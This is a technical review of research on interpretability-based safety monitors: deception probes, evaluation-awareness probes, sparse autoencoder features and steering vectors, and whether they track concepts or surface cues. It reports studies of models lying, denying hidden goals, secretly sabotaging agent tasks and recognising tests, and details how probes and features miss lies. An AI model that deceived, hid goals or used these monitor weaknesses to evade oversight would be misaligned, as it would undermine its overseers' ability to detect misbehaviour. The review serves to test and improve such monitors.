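| System prompt | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens read | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Natarajan and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes capture deceptive intent rather than the content of particular statements. The results are equally consistent with each probe having learned the wording of its own prompt. The share that a factor explains also depends on how widely the researchers varied it. The sets of facts varied in topic and sentence structure, but every reply was a factual statement, so more varied replies might have explained a larger share.

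Across ten deception datasets, probes trained with the default pair of prompts had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. Choosing the best prompt written for a specific kind of deception for each dataset gave a mean of 0.797, but this is too optimistic as an estimate for new data because the choice was based on test scores. Probes trained on part of each test dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. As with harmfulness, near-perfect scores are easy to get when the training and test texts come from the same source.

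Changing the kind of lie can reverse a probe's scores. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on direct lies and tested them on Mistral Small 24B. A logistic probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 when the model lied about itself in a game. When the model falsely denied having hazardous knowledge, five kinds of probe scored between 0.12 and 0.19, meaning they usually ranked the denials as more honest than the honest answers.

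Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents these two kinds of lie in opposite ways, but a surface cue could produce the same reversal. A false "I don't know how to do that" resembles an honest admission of ignorance, while the honest answer acknowledges hazardous knowledge and may sound more suspicious. Probes trained on this dataset reached about 0.95, so the information needed to detect these lies was available. Training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations did not solve the problem. The mixture was never the best training set, though each probe was trained on only 1,000 of its examples.

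### Follow-up questions that balance the words

Much larger training sets can be built so that no single word predicts the label. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. They avoid the problem of intent by labelling only knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false. About three quarters of the transcripts take an existing conversation and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The reply to that question can be true or false, whatever came before it:

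| First answer | Model then replies "Yes" | Model then replies "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | Lie |
| Deceptive | Lie | Honest |

If the four cases are equally common, neither the first answer nor the "Yes" or "No" predicts the label on its own. A classifier that adds up evidence from separate words would do no better than chance. Word frequency can't help either, since the same words occur equally often under both labels. A successful probe has to combine the reply with what it refers to.

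The probes can also use such questions when they monitor a model. After a transcript $T$, Hollinsworth and colleagues ask whether the model was truthful, fill in each possible reply in turn and subtract one score from the other:

$$c(T) = f(T,\text{"Yes"}) - f(T,\text{"No"})$$

To see what this removes, suppose that the score $f$ is a sum of a part that depends only on the transcript, a part that depends only on the reply, and a part that depends on how the two fit together:

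$$f(T,a) = g(T) + h(a) + m(T,a)$$

The term $g(T)$ cancels, which removes anything about the transcript that raises both scores equally, such as rare words, an alarming topic or a villainous character. The reply's own effect $h$ shifts every transcript's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking. The remaining difference measures how much better one reply fits the transcript than the other. A cue that affects the two scores differently would not cancel, for example if sarcasm made "Yes" look false but left "No" unchanged.

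The best of these probes detected sabotage by AI agents slightly better than the best language model that monitored only the agents' visible actions. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which some agents secretly carry out a second, harmful task, the probe's AUROC was 0.987 and the language model's was 0.977. In a similar test called BashArena, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976. The gap was wider when only 1% of harmless steps were flagged. At that rate, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage by Qwen3.5-397B than a Kimi K3 monitor did.

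The comparison slightly favours the probes, because the text monitors didn't receive the agent's system prompt, whereas activations can carry information from it. However, a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting a secret instruction, because steps that an agent took before starting the second task counted as harmless, even though it already had the instruction.

The strongest evidence against surface cues as the explanation comes from models that Hollinsworth and colleagues, among others, trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two such models can deny the same goal in identical words when only one of them has that goal. A probe distinguished the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. Word frequency and framing cannot explain this because the text is identical, but the models' weights differ, and a general difference in their activations could contribute. A separate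 comparison within each model avoids that problem but has to use denials of different goals. Its AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last.

A probe may not have been necessary for that success, since the model's own preference for "Yes" or "No" in answer to the follow-up question did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight models against 0.908 for the probe. Good results on sabotage and hidden goals also don't show how often these probes would flag a sarcastic remark or an actor's line.

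### Tests that look like tests

A probe for evaluation awareness is supposed to detect whether a model represents its input as a test. Researchers usually train it on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, which look very different. Multiple-choice options alone can distinguish many of the benchmark questions from the chats.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the purpose and format of prompts separately. A language model rewrote real user requests to look like tests, as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. For tests that look like chat, Devbunova used the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations. Devbunova trained the standard probe on Llama-3.1 8B activations from 1,076 benchmark questions and as many real chats of similar length, and a second probe on all four groups of prompts. The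 table shows how many prompts each probe classified as tests.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in chat format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests in chat format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's output depended on the format of the request in every group. Rewriting requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than tone. Some of the rewrites had accidentally included a solution, but these leaked answers did not cause the effect, since removing them raised the share flagged as tests from 55–70% to about 95%.

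Devbunova concludes, on weaker evidence, that the second probe learned the actual difference between tests and real use. The held-out prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, so the probe could have learned to recognise each source. The opening line of a benchmark dialogue also contains few signs that it belongs to a test, which makes a score of 100% suspicious. Both probes classified every prompt from AdvBench and HarmBench as real use, although these are safety benchmarks. Training on all four groups removed the dependence on layout, but the probe may now depend on other cues instead.

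### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

The framing of a test can change a result even when the tasks stay exactly the same. Noël wrote six framings that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use, then put identical tasks inside each. Every combination of the two kinds gives a difference-of-means direction, or 36 in total. The test data were 400 prompts that other researchers had labelled as testing or deployment. Each direction's score was

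$$\max_{\text{layers}}\;|\text{AUROC} - 0.5|$$

Studies of evaluation awareness had used this score to examine whether larger models are more aware of tests, and two had found opposite trends. Noël could produce either trend in four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters by changing the framings. In three examples chosen to illustrate this, the evaluation framing stayed the same and the ordinary-use framing changed, and the correlation between score and model size was +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Across all 36 combinations of framings, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative.

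Four models are too few to establish a trend with size, but the differences between framings were not just noise, because each framing gave similar slopes on separate halves of the test prompts. Correlations of both signs also appeared in six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models, although most were positive.

The directions also differed between framings. Two directions from the same framings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while two from different framings had an average cosine of 0.37. That average includes pairs that share one of their two framings. According to Noël, 27% of the directions' variance is common to all framings, 40% is specific to the evaluation framing and 32% to the framing for ordinary use. Two directions with no framing in common should therefore have a cosine of only about 0.27. This suggests some shared content, but most of each direction comes from its particular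 wording.

Adding more tasks wouldn't solve this problem. Noël estimates how reliably a study ranks models with

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V_{\text{models}}}{V_{\text{models}} + E}, \qquad E = \frac{V_{\text{framing}}}{k} + \frac{V_{\text{prompts}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{other}}}{kn}$$

Here $V_{\text{models}}$ is the variance between models, and $E$ is the error. The variances in $E$ measure how much the ranking changes with the framing, with the test prompts and for other reasons. The numbers of framings and groups of prompts are $k$ and $n$. A perfectly reliable study would score 1, and researchers often aim for 0.8. With one framing and one group of prompts, the score is 0.018. Unlimited prompts would raise it only to 0.021, but unlimited framings would raise it to 0.54. If models differ as much as published scores imply, about nine framings would reach 0.8.

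### Directions without content

Noël also checked whether word counts or length could predict the labels in the test data. The prompts labelled "testing" are artificial multiple-choice questions, and those labelled "deployment" are real requests. Word counts separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993, the same as for Arditi and colleagues' harmful and harmless instructions. Words like "choice" and "would" indicated a test, while "write", "message" and "me" indicated real use. Length was a much weaker predictor, with an AUROC of 0.595.

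When words separate the classes this well, many directions will separate them to some extent. The score exaggerates this separation because it uses the best of 24 to 36 layers and counts a reversed ranking of the classes as equally good. A direction's score should therefore be compared with the score of a direction without content, not with zero. Noël built such directions using the scrambled labels described earlier, starting from 204 questions that one of the earlier studies released.

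Across four Qwen2.5 models and two prompt formats, the content-free directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. For the largest model, the published score was 0.190, and the content-free average was 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other. One model beat the content-free directions by two standard deviations when the instructions were in the system prompt, and two others did when the instructions were in the user's message. The released code doesn't record which format produced the published numbers.

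Refusal directions went through the same check. Across the 11 combinations of model and concept, the real directions scored between 0.9 standard deviations below the content-free average and 2.9 above it. Refusal and evaluation awareness had similar margins, although length alone separates the refusal data much better (0.799). How easily surface features separate two classes therefore doesn't determine a direction's margin over the control.

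Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2025 that evaluation awareness rises with model size across 15 models, with a correlation of 0.60. When Noël subtracted the score that choosing the best layer would produce by chance, the correlation fell only to 0.56. This correction is milder than the content-free control, which Noël could not run on those models, so the trend may still depend on the framing.

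### Do larger models look past the format?

Devbunova's standard probe depended on format, but the model may use better evidence. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, studied how six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters decide whether a prompt is a test. They used a larger model to sort the six models' explanations of their decisions into types.

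In models below 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned the layout of the task or artificial details such as invented names. In larger models, including Gemma 3 12B, this share fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons concerned the purpose of the prompt or a benchmark the model recognised.

Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each token contributed to the decision in two Phi-3 models. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total contribution in the smaller model and 45% in the larger one. They see this as a shift from isolated cues to the meaning of the whole prompt. But the prompts for this experiment were built around formatting and artificial details, so the wider spread could mean that the larger model combines more surface cues. The models' explanations have a similar weakness, because stated reasons may not match a model's computation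 and larger models may just be better at producing sophisticated reasons.

### Where word frequency could enter

Most of these experiments concern framing, layout or falsehood. Only the likely-text control comes close to testing word frequency, but it varies a token's probability in context rather than its overall frequency. Some of the other designs still balance word frequency as a side effect.

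| Comparison | Word frequency on the two sides |
|---|---|
| Likely and unlikely endings | Probably different, since likely tokens are often common |
| Statements pooled with their negations | Equal for the names |
| One fact after an honest or a deceptive system prompt | Equal in the reply, different in the prompt |
| "Yes" and "No" after honest and deceptive answers | Equal if the four cases are equally common |
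| Benchmark questions and chats | Not balanced |
| Identical tasks in 36 pairs of framings | Equal in the tasks, different in the framings |

The framings make it easy to test for frequency directly, because the tasks are identical and any difference in word frequency between the two sides comes from a few sentences of framing text. Researchers could calculate that difference for each of the 36 pairs and check whether it predicts the direction's score or its projection onto a frequency direction. If it does, part of the apparent sensitivity to framing is sensitivity to rare words.

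## Sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn features from ordinary text without labels, so prompt wording can't shape those features the way it shapes a probe. Wording affects which features researchers later choose and how they name them. For example, they may label a feature "deception" because it activates on the word "lie".

### How a feature gets a safety label

Some researchers choose features by comparing a model's activations under two conditions. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) does this with truthful and deceptive instructions, and calls the two features in each layer that differ most "deception-associated". The two kinds of instruction contain different words, so these features could be responding to the wording.

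Other studies start from example texts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic first released in 2024, illustrates each safety-relevant feature with texts from among the 20 that activate it most, and uses steering experiments to check that the feature affects the model's output. It also cautions that the mere existence of such features shouldn't change views of how dangerous models are.

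An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so a language model usually writes a description of each one from the text that activates it most. Safety researchers then search these descriptions. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) uses a language model to pick out safety-relevant features from their descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) selects 1,598 features whose descriptions match words such as "lie" or "deceit" and trains a classifier on them. The classifier catches most lies even at a false positive rate of 0.1%. But a classifier with so many inputs can use anything that separates its training examples, so this result doesn't show that the descriptions are right. Training a second classifier on 1,598 random features would show how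 much selecting features by description helps.

Labels can also come from the model's vocabulary. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) finds eight features that change a model's safety behaviour when used for steering, and lists the tokens whose vectors are most similar to each feature's direction. One feature is described as "distinguishing benign from harmful intent". Its token list begins with "context", "situation" and "intent", which fit the description but are far less specific.

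### Features from a model that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a good explanation of a feature shows that the feature reflects something the model has learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on the same models with random weights. The random models are a control, as shuffled Wikipedia was for word embeddings, because they receive real text but have learned nothing from it.

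For each SAE, they sampled 100 features and used Llama 3.1 70B to write an explanation of each one. In a test called fuzzing, they then gave the same model texts with some tokens marked, and it used the explanation to judge whether the feature activated on those tokens. They scored these judgments by AUROC.

| Version of Pythia | What is random | Explanation score | Spread over different tokens |
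|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | Well above chance | Grows with depth |
| Re-randomised | All weights, or all except the token vectors, with their original mean and variance | Close to the trained model, especially in large models | Small at all depths |
| Before training | The initial weights | Close to the trained model, especially in large models | Small at all depths |
| Noise input | A new random vector for every occurrence of a token | Near chance | Large |

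In the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The noise input shows that the random versions depend on each word having a consistent input vector. A random network still receives the same vector each time "small" occurs and passes that information through its layers, so an SAE can learn a feature for "small". With the noise input, each occurrence gets a new vector, so the SAE has no consistent pattern to learn.

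The examples show that explanations can give features broader meanings than their activations support. One feature of a re-randomised model activates on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its explanation describes nouns for individuals or entities that have authority over something. Another activates on "tasks", and its explanation mentions responsibilities and jobs in a professional context. If a feature for the word "betrayal" were explained the same way, the explanation could easily read like a description of deceptive behaviour.

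Bricken and colleagues had found in 2023 that explanation scores did separate trained from random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues see a similar gap in their smallest models, but it narrows as the models grow. They suggest that larger SAEs have more specific features, which are easier to explain. Their SAEs grew with the models, so the experiment doesn't show whether model size or SAE size narrowed the gap.

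### Token entropy

To measure what the explanation score misses, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. Let $p_t$ be token $t$'s share of the feature's total activation in its top examples. The token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A feature that activates on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activation is spread equally over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as expected if later features were more abstract, but stayed low in random models.

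Entropy alone doesn't identify meaningful features, since the noise-input features had high entropy but no explainable pattern. Combining entropy with the explanation score is more informative. In the random models, features that activated on many different tokens tended to have poor explanations. Only the trained model also had features with both high entropy and a high explanation score. A deception feature with both properties would be better supported than one with only a high explanation score.

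Heap and colleagues claim only that average explanation scores can't show that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them. Token entropy doesn't measure word frequency. A feature for "the" and a feature for "ransomware" would both score 0, although only the second responds to a rare word.

### Random parts and repeated training

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized part of the SAE rather than the language model. One version froze the random directions used to rebuild activations, another froze the random weights that determine when a feature activates, and a third let the directions move only slightly from random starting points. They report scores of 0.87 for these versions and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs on explanations, 0.69 and 0.72 on detecting known concepts with a few features, and 0.73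 and 0.72 on editing facts.

These baselines are only partly random, because the rest of each SAE still learns from a trained model's activations. In the third version, each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. That leaves up to 36% of its squared length free, so its cosine with a meaningful direction could reach about 0.6, whereas two random directions in this model would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The close results therefore show that full training barely improves benchmark scores, but they don't show that the features are random.

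Their experiment with artificial data bears more directly on frequency. They built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. The most common features were active in about one example in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

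SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction, and a common feature improves the reconstruction of many more examples than a rare one. If deception is rare in the text used to train an SAE, the SAE may have no feature for it. A search for the most deception-related feature will still return one, perhaps for a common word that often appears in stories about lying.

Retraining an SAE shows which of its features depend on chance. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 layer, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. Stable features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable ones in at most 5%.

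| | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens that activate them, on average | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Explanations that mention "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Explanations that mention "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |

Unstable features were rarer and more often tied to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them hardly affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions. Most features were stable, since the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs.

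A safety feature that disappears when the SAE is retrained with a new seed is a poor basis for a monitor, but stability doesn't show that a feature's label is right. Some stable features respond to a single word, and a feature for the word "bomb" could reappear in every SAE. Unstable features are not pure noise, since those from different SAEs occupied much the same part of the activation space, which each SAE had divided differently. A rare concept could therefore be present in the model without having a consistent feature of its own.

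### Why sparsity can favour a cue word

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect SAEs to pick up cue words. They study reasoning, which models often write out with recurring words such as "wait" or "let". In their simplified description, the activation for a piece of reasoning is

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

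where $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of a cue that is always present and $\mathbf{g}$ is the content, which varies randomly over many other directions. An SAE with a standard sparsity penalty $\lambda$ must pay for every unit of activity. If its directions match the true ones and are at right angles, the best code shrinks each coordinate $x_i$ of the activation by $\lambda/2$ and sets the small ones to zero:

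$$z_i = \operatorname{sign}(x_i)\,\max(|x_i| - \lambda/2,\; 0)$$

Suppose the cue and the content are equally strong, with $a = b = 1$, and the content varies over 100 directions. The cue has a coordinate of 1, while a typical content coordinate is about 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the code sets every coordinate smaller than 0.25 in magnitude to zero. It keeps 56% of the cue's squared length but only about 0.2% of the content's. Many newer SAEs instead keep a fixed number of the largest coordinates, and Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for them.

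The argument assumes that content has no recurring patterns. If certain reasoning steps occur often, an SAE could learn a feature for each. The cue also has an advantage outside SAEs. A difference of means between reasoning and other text would keep only the cue, because the argument treats content as averaging to zero. An SAE's sparsity also removes most of the content from each individual activation. Ma and colleagues present the argument as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of SAE training.

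### Injecting the cue words

Ma and colleagues first compared reasoning text with ordinary web text from the Pile dataset. The reasoning text was either worked mathematics problems or general questions with written-out reasoning. For each feature, they took the highest activation in every 64-token text and computed Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average for reasoning text and the average for web text, divided by the pooled standard deviation. They kept the 100 features with the largest $d$ as candidates.

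They then found the tokens that activated each candidate most and inserted a few of them into web text. They tried putting three tokens at the start, scattering them, replacing existing words, and adding short phrases or tokens with their usual context. If a feature tracks reasoning, a few stray words shouldn't activate it much. For each feature, they report the largest increase in activation under any of these methods, again measured as Cohen's $d$.

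| Model | Candidates with at least a small increase ($d \geq 0.2$) | Candidates with a large increase ($d \geq 0.8$) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 45–83% | 23–54% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72–90% | 39–66% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 59–77% | 25–46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67–83% | 26–37% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43–46% | 6–8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43–56% | 1–2% |

Ma and colleagues take their headline range of 45% to 90% from the 14 main configurations, which use the first three models. There are 22 configurations in all, including two that ranked the candidates by other measures and gave 95% and 96%. The headline range includes effects as small as $d = 0.2$, at which a text with injected words has a higher activation than one without them only about 56% of the time. The share of large increases is better evidence that the words by themselves activate a feature, and it varies from 1% in Gemma 2 2B to 66% in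 Gemma 3 4B.

Inserting any unusual words could also change some activations, especially when only the best result from several methods is counted. Injecting another feature's top tokens would show how much of the increase is specific to the feature's own words. Mathematics problems and web pages differ in topic and vocabulary as well as in reasoning, so comparing them to choose candidate features was likely to select many that respond to mathematical language. Comparing more closely matched texts might yield fewer features that respond to single words.

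### Looking for counterexamples

A feature that passes the injection test may still respond to a longer pattern. Ma and colleagues therefore used Gemini 3 Pro to examine up to 20 of the remaining candidates in each configuration. Gemini was given a feature's top tokens and examples, proposed what the feature detects, and wrote two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that activated the feature to at least half its maximum on the reasoning examples. The other was a paraphrase of a reasoning example that kept the meaning but lowered the activation to less than 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had three of each.

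It classified none of the 248 features in the main configurations as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or formal phrases such as "We are given".

The standard is very strict, which makes the zero less striking. A feature could distinguish reasoning from other text most of the time and still fail after ten rounds of deliberate attempts to find counterexamples. It would help to know whether any feature can pass, such as one for a simple, well-understood concept. The counterexamples are still useful, because each one shows a specific situation in which a monitor based on that feature would fail.

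Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast. Information about reasoning could still be spread over many features, or one feature could respond to both a cue and the reasoning itself. Their result concerns reasoning, so applying it to safety features is an extrapolation. The argument fits refusal well, because refusals often contain stock words. Two of the eight safety features in *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* have "sorry", "cannot" and "inappropriate" as their top tokens, and Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which refusal features correlate with particular refusal phrases. Deception has no comparable stock words, because a lie can use the same words as an honest statement.

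### Features labelled "deception"

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether features with deception labels activate when a model lies. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to hidden teams. Each model received a game transcript in which it secretly led one team and the other players asked which team it was on. Telling the truth would probably lose the game. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

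The researchers then examined Gemma 2 with a public set of SAE features. The features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" stayed inactive during most of the lies, even though the game has a rule against lying. Only a feature for secrecy activated reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning deception-related features up or down did not stop the lies, although turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

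These features most likely respond to text about deception, such as a story of betrayal, rather than to a model's own false statements. Their labels came from examples of such text. But DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary and report no activation rates. The study shows that deception features can miss lies, but doesn't test whether a few words can activate them. One could test this by inserting a feature's top tokens into honest text, with equally rare words from other topics as a control for frequency.

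A second experiment by the same team illustrates the risk of choosing features by contrasting two outcomes. They gave Llama models 149 prompts that invited insider trading and ranked features by how much they differed between cases where the model made the trade and cases where it refused. The top features had labels such as "Financial trading transactions", "Trade execution code patterns" and "Quantity fields in structured data". DeLeeuw and colleagues interpret these features as a sign of meaningful ethical decision-making. But the labels describe the content of trades, and legal trades would probably activate these features too.

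A probe that combines many SAE features can still learn the vocabulary of its training texts. Moustafa and colleagues trained deception probes on Gemma 2 27B, using either its activations or the SAE features computed from them. On most datasets, the features gave similar or slightly lower scores than the activations. The main exception was the "harm-pressure" setting, in which signs of deception overlap with other safety-related signals. The features improved some scores there.

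### Features for whole passages

If SAEs favour single words because they encode one token at a time, encoding longer passages might help. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen3.5 9B activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. One version, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs its input passage's average. Another, Cross-Chunk, predicts the neighbouring passage's average, which should favour information that both passages share over the exact wording of either.

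A language model assessed 1,000 features sampled from a Mean-Chunk SAE and 1,000 from a standard token-level SAE, checking whether each feature's top examples shared a concept that no simple surface rule could explain. It judged that 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk features and 17.2% of the token-level features met this criterion.

They also tested five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, in which someone revises a plan after hitting an obstacle. For each kind, they chose one feature per SAE and set its threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of ordinary documents. A language model then rewrote 100 test passages in two ways, once removing cue words such as "wait" but keeping the reasoning, and once removing the reasoning but keeping the cue words. With the cue words removed, the Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66% of the backtracking passages, while the features from two token-level SAEs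 detected less than 5%.

However, the test favors the passage-level SAEs. The rewrites removed the words that had activated the token-level features, but there was no similar step to remove the words that had contributed most to the Mean-Chunk feature. On the original passages, one of the token-level SAEs had the highest recall.

Wang and colleagues also average two rates across all five kinds of reasoning: how often a feature detects reasoning without cue words, and how often it stays inactive when cue words appear without reasoning. A feature that never activates would score 50%. The token-level SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9%, and three versions that combine the Mean-Chunk and Cross-Chunk methods scored 59.2% to 64.0%. The passage-level features do detect some reasoning without cue words, but the combined versions scored only 9 to 14 points above the 50% baseline.

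The experiments don't include safety features. Averaging over a passage dilutes the effect of a single rare word, but if the passage uses rare words throughout, its average activation will still reflect their rarity. Predicting the neighbouring passage may reinforce the effect of word frequency, since two passages from the same technical document usually have similarly rare vocabulary.

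## What steering experiments can show

Steering experiments can show that adding a safety direction to the activations changes the model's behaviour, but not that it does so by representing the concept it is named after. A vector can also cause refusals by making "I'm sorry" more likely, without affecting how the model judges the request. Even so, people often cite the behaviour change when someone doubts what a direction represents.

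### What a steering vector has to beat

The simplest null direction is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. It tests whether adding any vector of that length would have the same effect. This is a weak test because a random vector is almost orthogonal to the concept direction and lies mostly along directions in which activations hardly vary.

A stricter null direction is a random mixture of the top principal components. It pushes the model along the directions in which its activations vary most, so it is more likely to change the model's output.

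A third kind comes from shuffled labels, as in Noël's control, which gives each pair's difference a random sign before averaging.

Equal length doesn't guarantee an equal disturbance, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and weakly to others. The strictest comparisons therefore match vectors by how much they change the model's predictions on unrelated text. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities without steering, $p$, and with it, $p'$:

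$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_w p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{p'(w)}$$

It is 0 if steering changes nothing. If a model gave two tokens equal probability and steering changed the split to 71% and 29%, the divergence would be about 0.1. For small pushes, the divergence grows with the square of the steering coefficient $\alpha$:

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\,\mathbf{v}^\top F\,\mathbf{v}$$

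The matrix $F$ measures how strongly the predictions respond to each direction. With any of the three kinds of null direction, researchers can adjust $\alpha$ until two vectors disturb the model equally. Sadeghi and Becker matched their steering strengths on the same principle.

### SteerCheck

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) combined all of these controls in *STEERCHECK*. They tested a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, or less likely to agree with whatever the user believes. They computed the vector as a difference of means between paired answers, a method called contrastive activation addition (CAA). For each of 128 questions, they measured how much steering raised the score of the non-sycophantic answer relative to the sycophantic one.

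The average increase in log-odds was 4.23, which multiplies the odds between the two answers by about 70. Luo and colleagues compared this increase with the changes produced by 320 null directions of each kind, all adjusted to a KL divergence of 0.09 to 0.11 on neutral prompts. They chose the coefficients without looking at the effect on sycophancy.

| Null directions | 95th percentile of their effects | Draws that beat the real vector | Standard deviation of their cosines with it | Draws with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
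|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Random, within the top eight components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.34 | 8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.58 | 25% |

The real vector had a larger effect than every random vector but a smaller effect than four shuffled ones, which gives $p = 5/321 = 0.016$. It therefore narrowly failed the threshold of 0.01 that Luo and colleagues had set in advance, though it would have passed at the more common 0.05. The more important result is how close the shuffled vectors came to the real vector's effect.

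A second part of the test covered the questions on which steering worked worst. The vector moved the score by 1.5 or more in the wrong direction on at least seven of the 128 questions. At least a quarter of the null directions of each kind did no worse than that, so the vector failed this part too. Luo and colleagues don't know how sensitive this part of the test is, so they don't treat the failure as evidence that the vector lacks a specific effect.

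A vector for continuing an English text in French passed the full test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and a vector for less toxic text passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. The shuffling rests on the assumption that either order of a pair is equally likely if the concept plays no role. None of the three passes held in a further check that slightly relaxed this assumption.

### Why shuffled vectors resemble the real one

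All four shuffled vectors that beat the real one had a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 with it. Shuffling was supposed to remove the concept, so this similarity needs an explanation.

Suppose every pair of answers had the same difference $\mathbf{d}$. With random signs, the average of 128 such differences is still a positive or negative multiple of $\mathbf{d}$, though typically only about a tenth as long because most of the signs cancel. Rescaling all vectors to produce the same disturbance restores it to full strength, so the "null" vector becomes the real vector or its exact opposite.

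Real differences vary, so the match is only partial. Luo and colleagues derive an approximation for the spread of the cosines:

$$\text{SD}(\cos) \approx A = \frac{\text{rms}(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{u})}{\text{rms}(\|\mathbf{d}_i\|)}$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the difference for pair $i$, $\mathbf{u}$ is the real vector scaled to length 1, and rms is the root mean square over all pairs. The quantity $A$ measures how much of a typical pair's difference lies along the real vector. It was 0.61 for the sycophancy vector, close to the measured spread of 0.58. The number of pairs doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more pairs would not make shuffled vectors less similar to the real one. The spread ranged from 0.44 to 0.92 across 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, all from two related Qwen models.

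The comparison therefore discards part of the evidence, because stretching the shuffled vectors removes a difference in length. If the differences within the pairs point in a similar direction, their average is long, and shuffling makes it much shorter. Comparing the lengths before stretching would show whether the differences align more than expected by chance, but not what their shared direction represents.

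Matching by KL divergence also increases the effect of null vectors that partly resemble the real one. In Luo and colleagues' data, directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real vector had 73% of its effect, and those with a cosine of 0.5 had 85%. If a null vector had a cosine of 0.3 to the real vector and its other components hardly affected the model's predictions, then at equal length it would move activations 30% as far in the real vector's direction. Matching the KL divergence would require a coefficient about three times larger, which would move them nearly as far as the real vector does. A large effect from such a vector therefore doesn't mean that unrelated directions work equally well.

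Luo and colleagues recommend reporting $A$ and the distribution of cosines alongside any comparison with shuffled vectors. Both need only the stored activations.

### Do the frontier results disagree?

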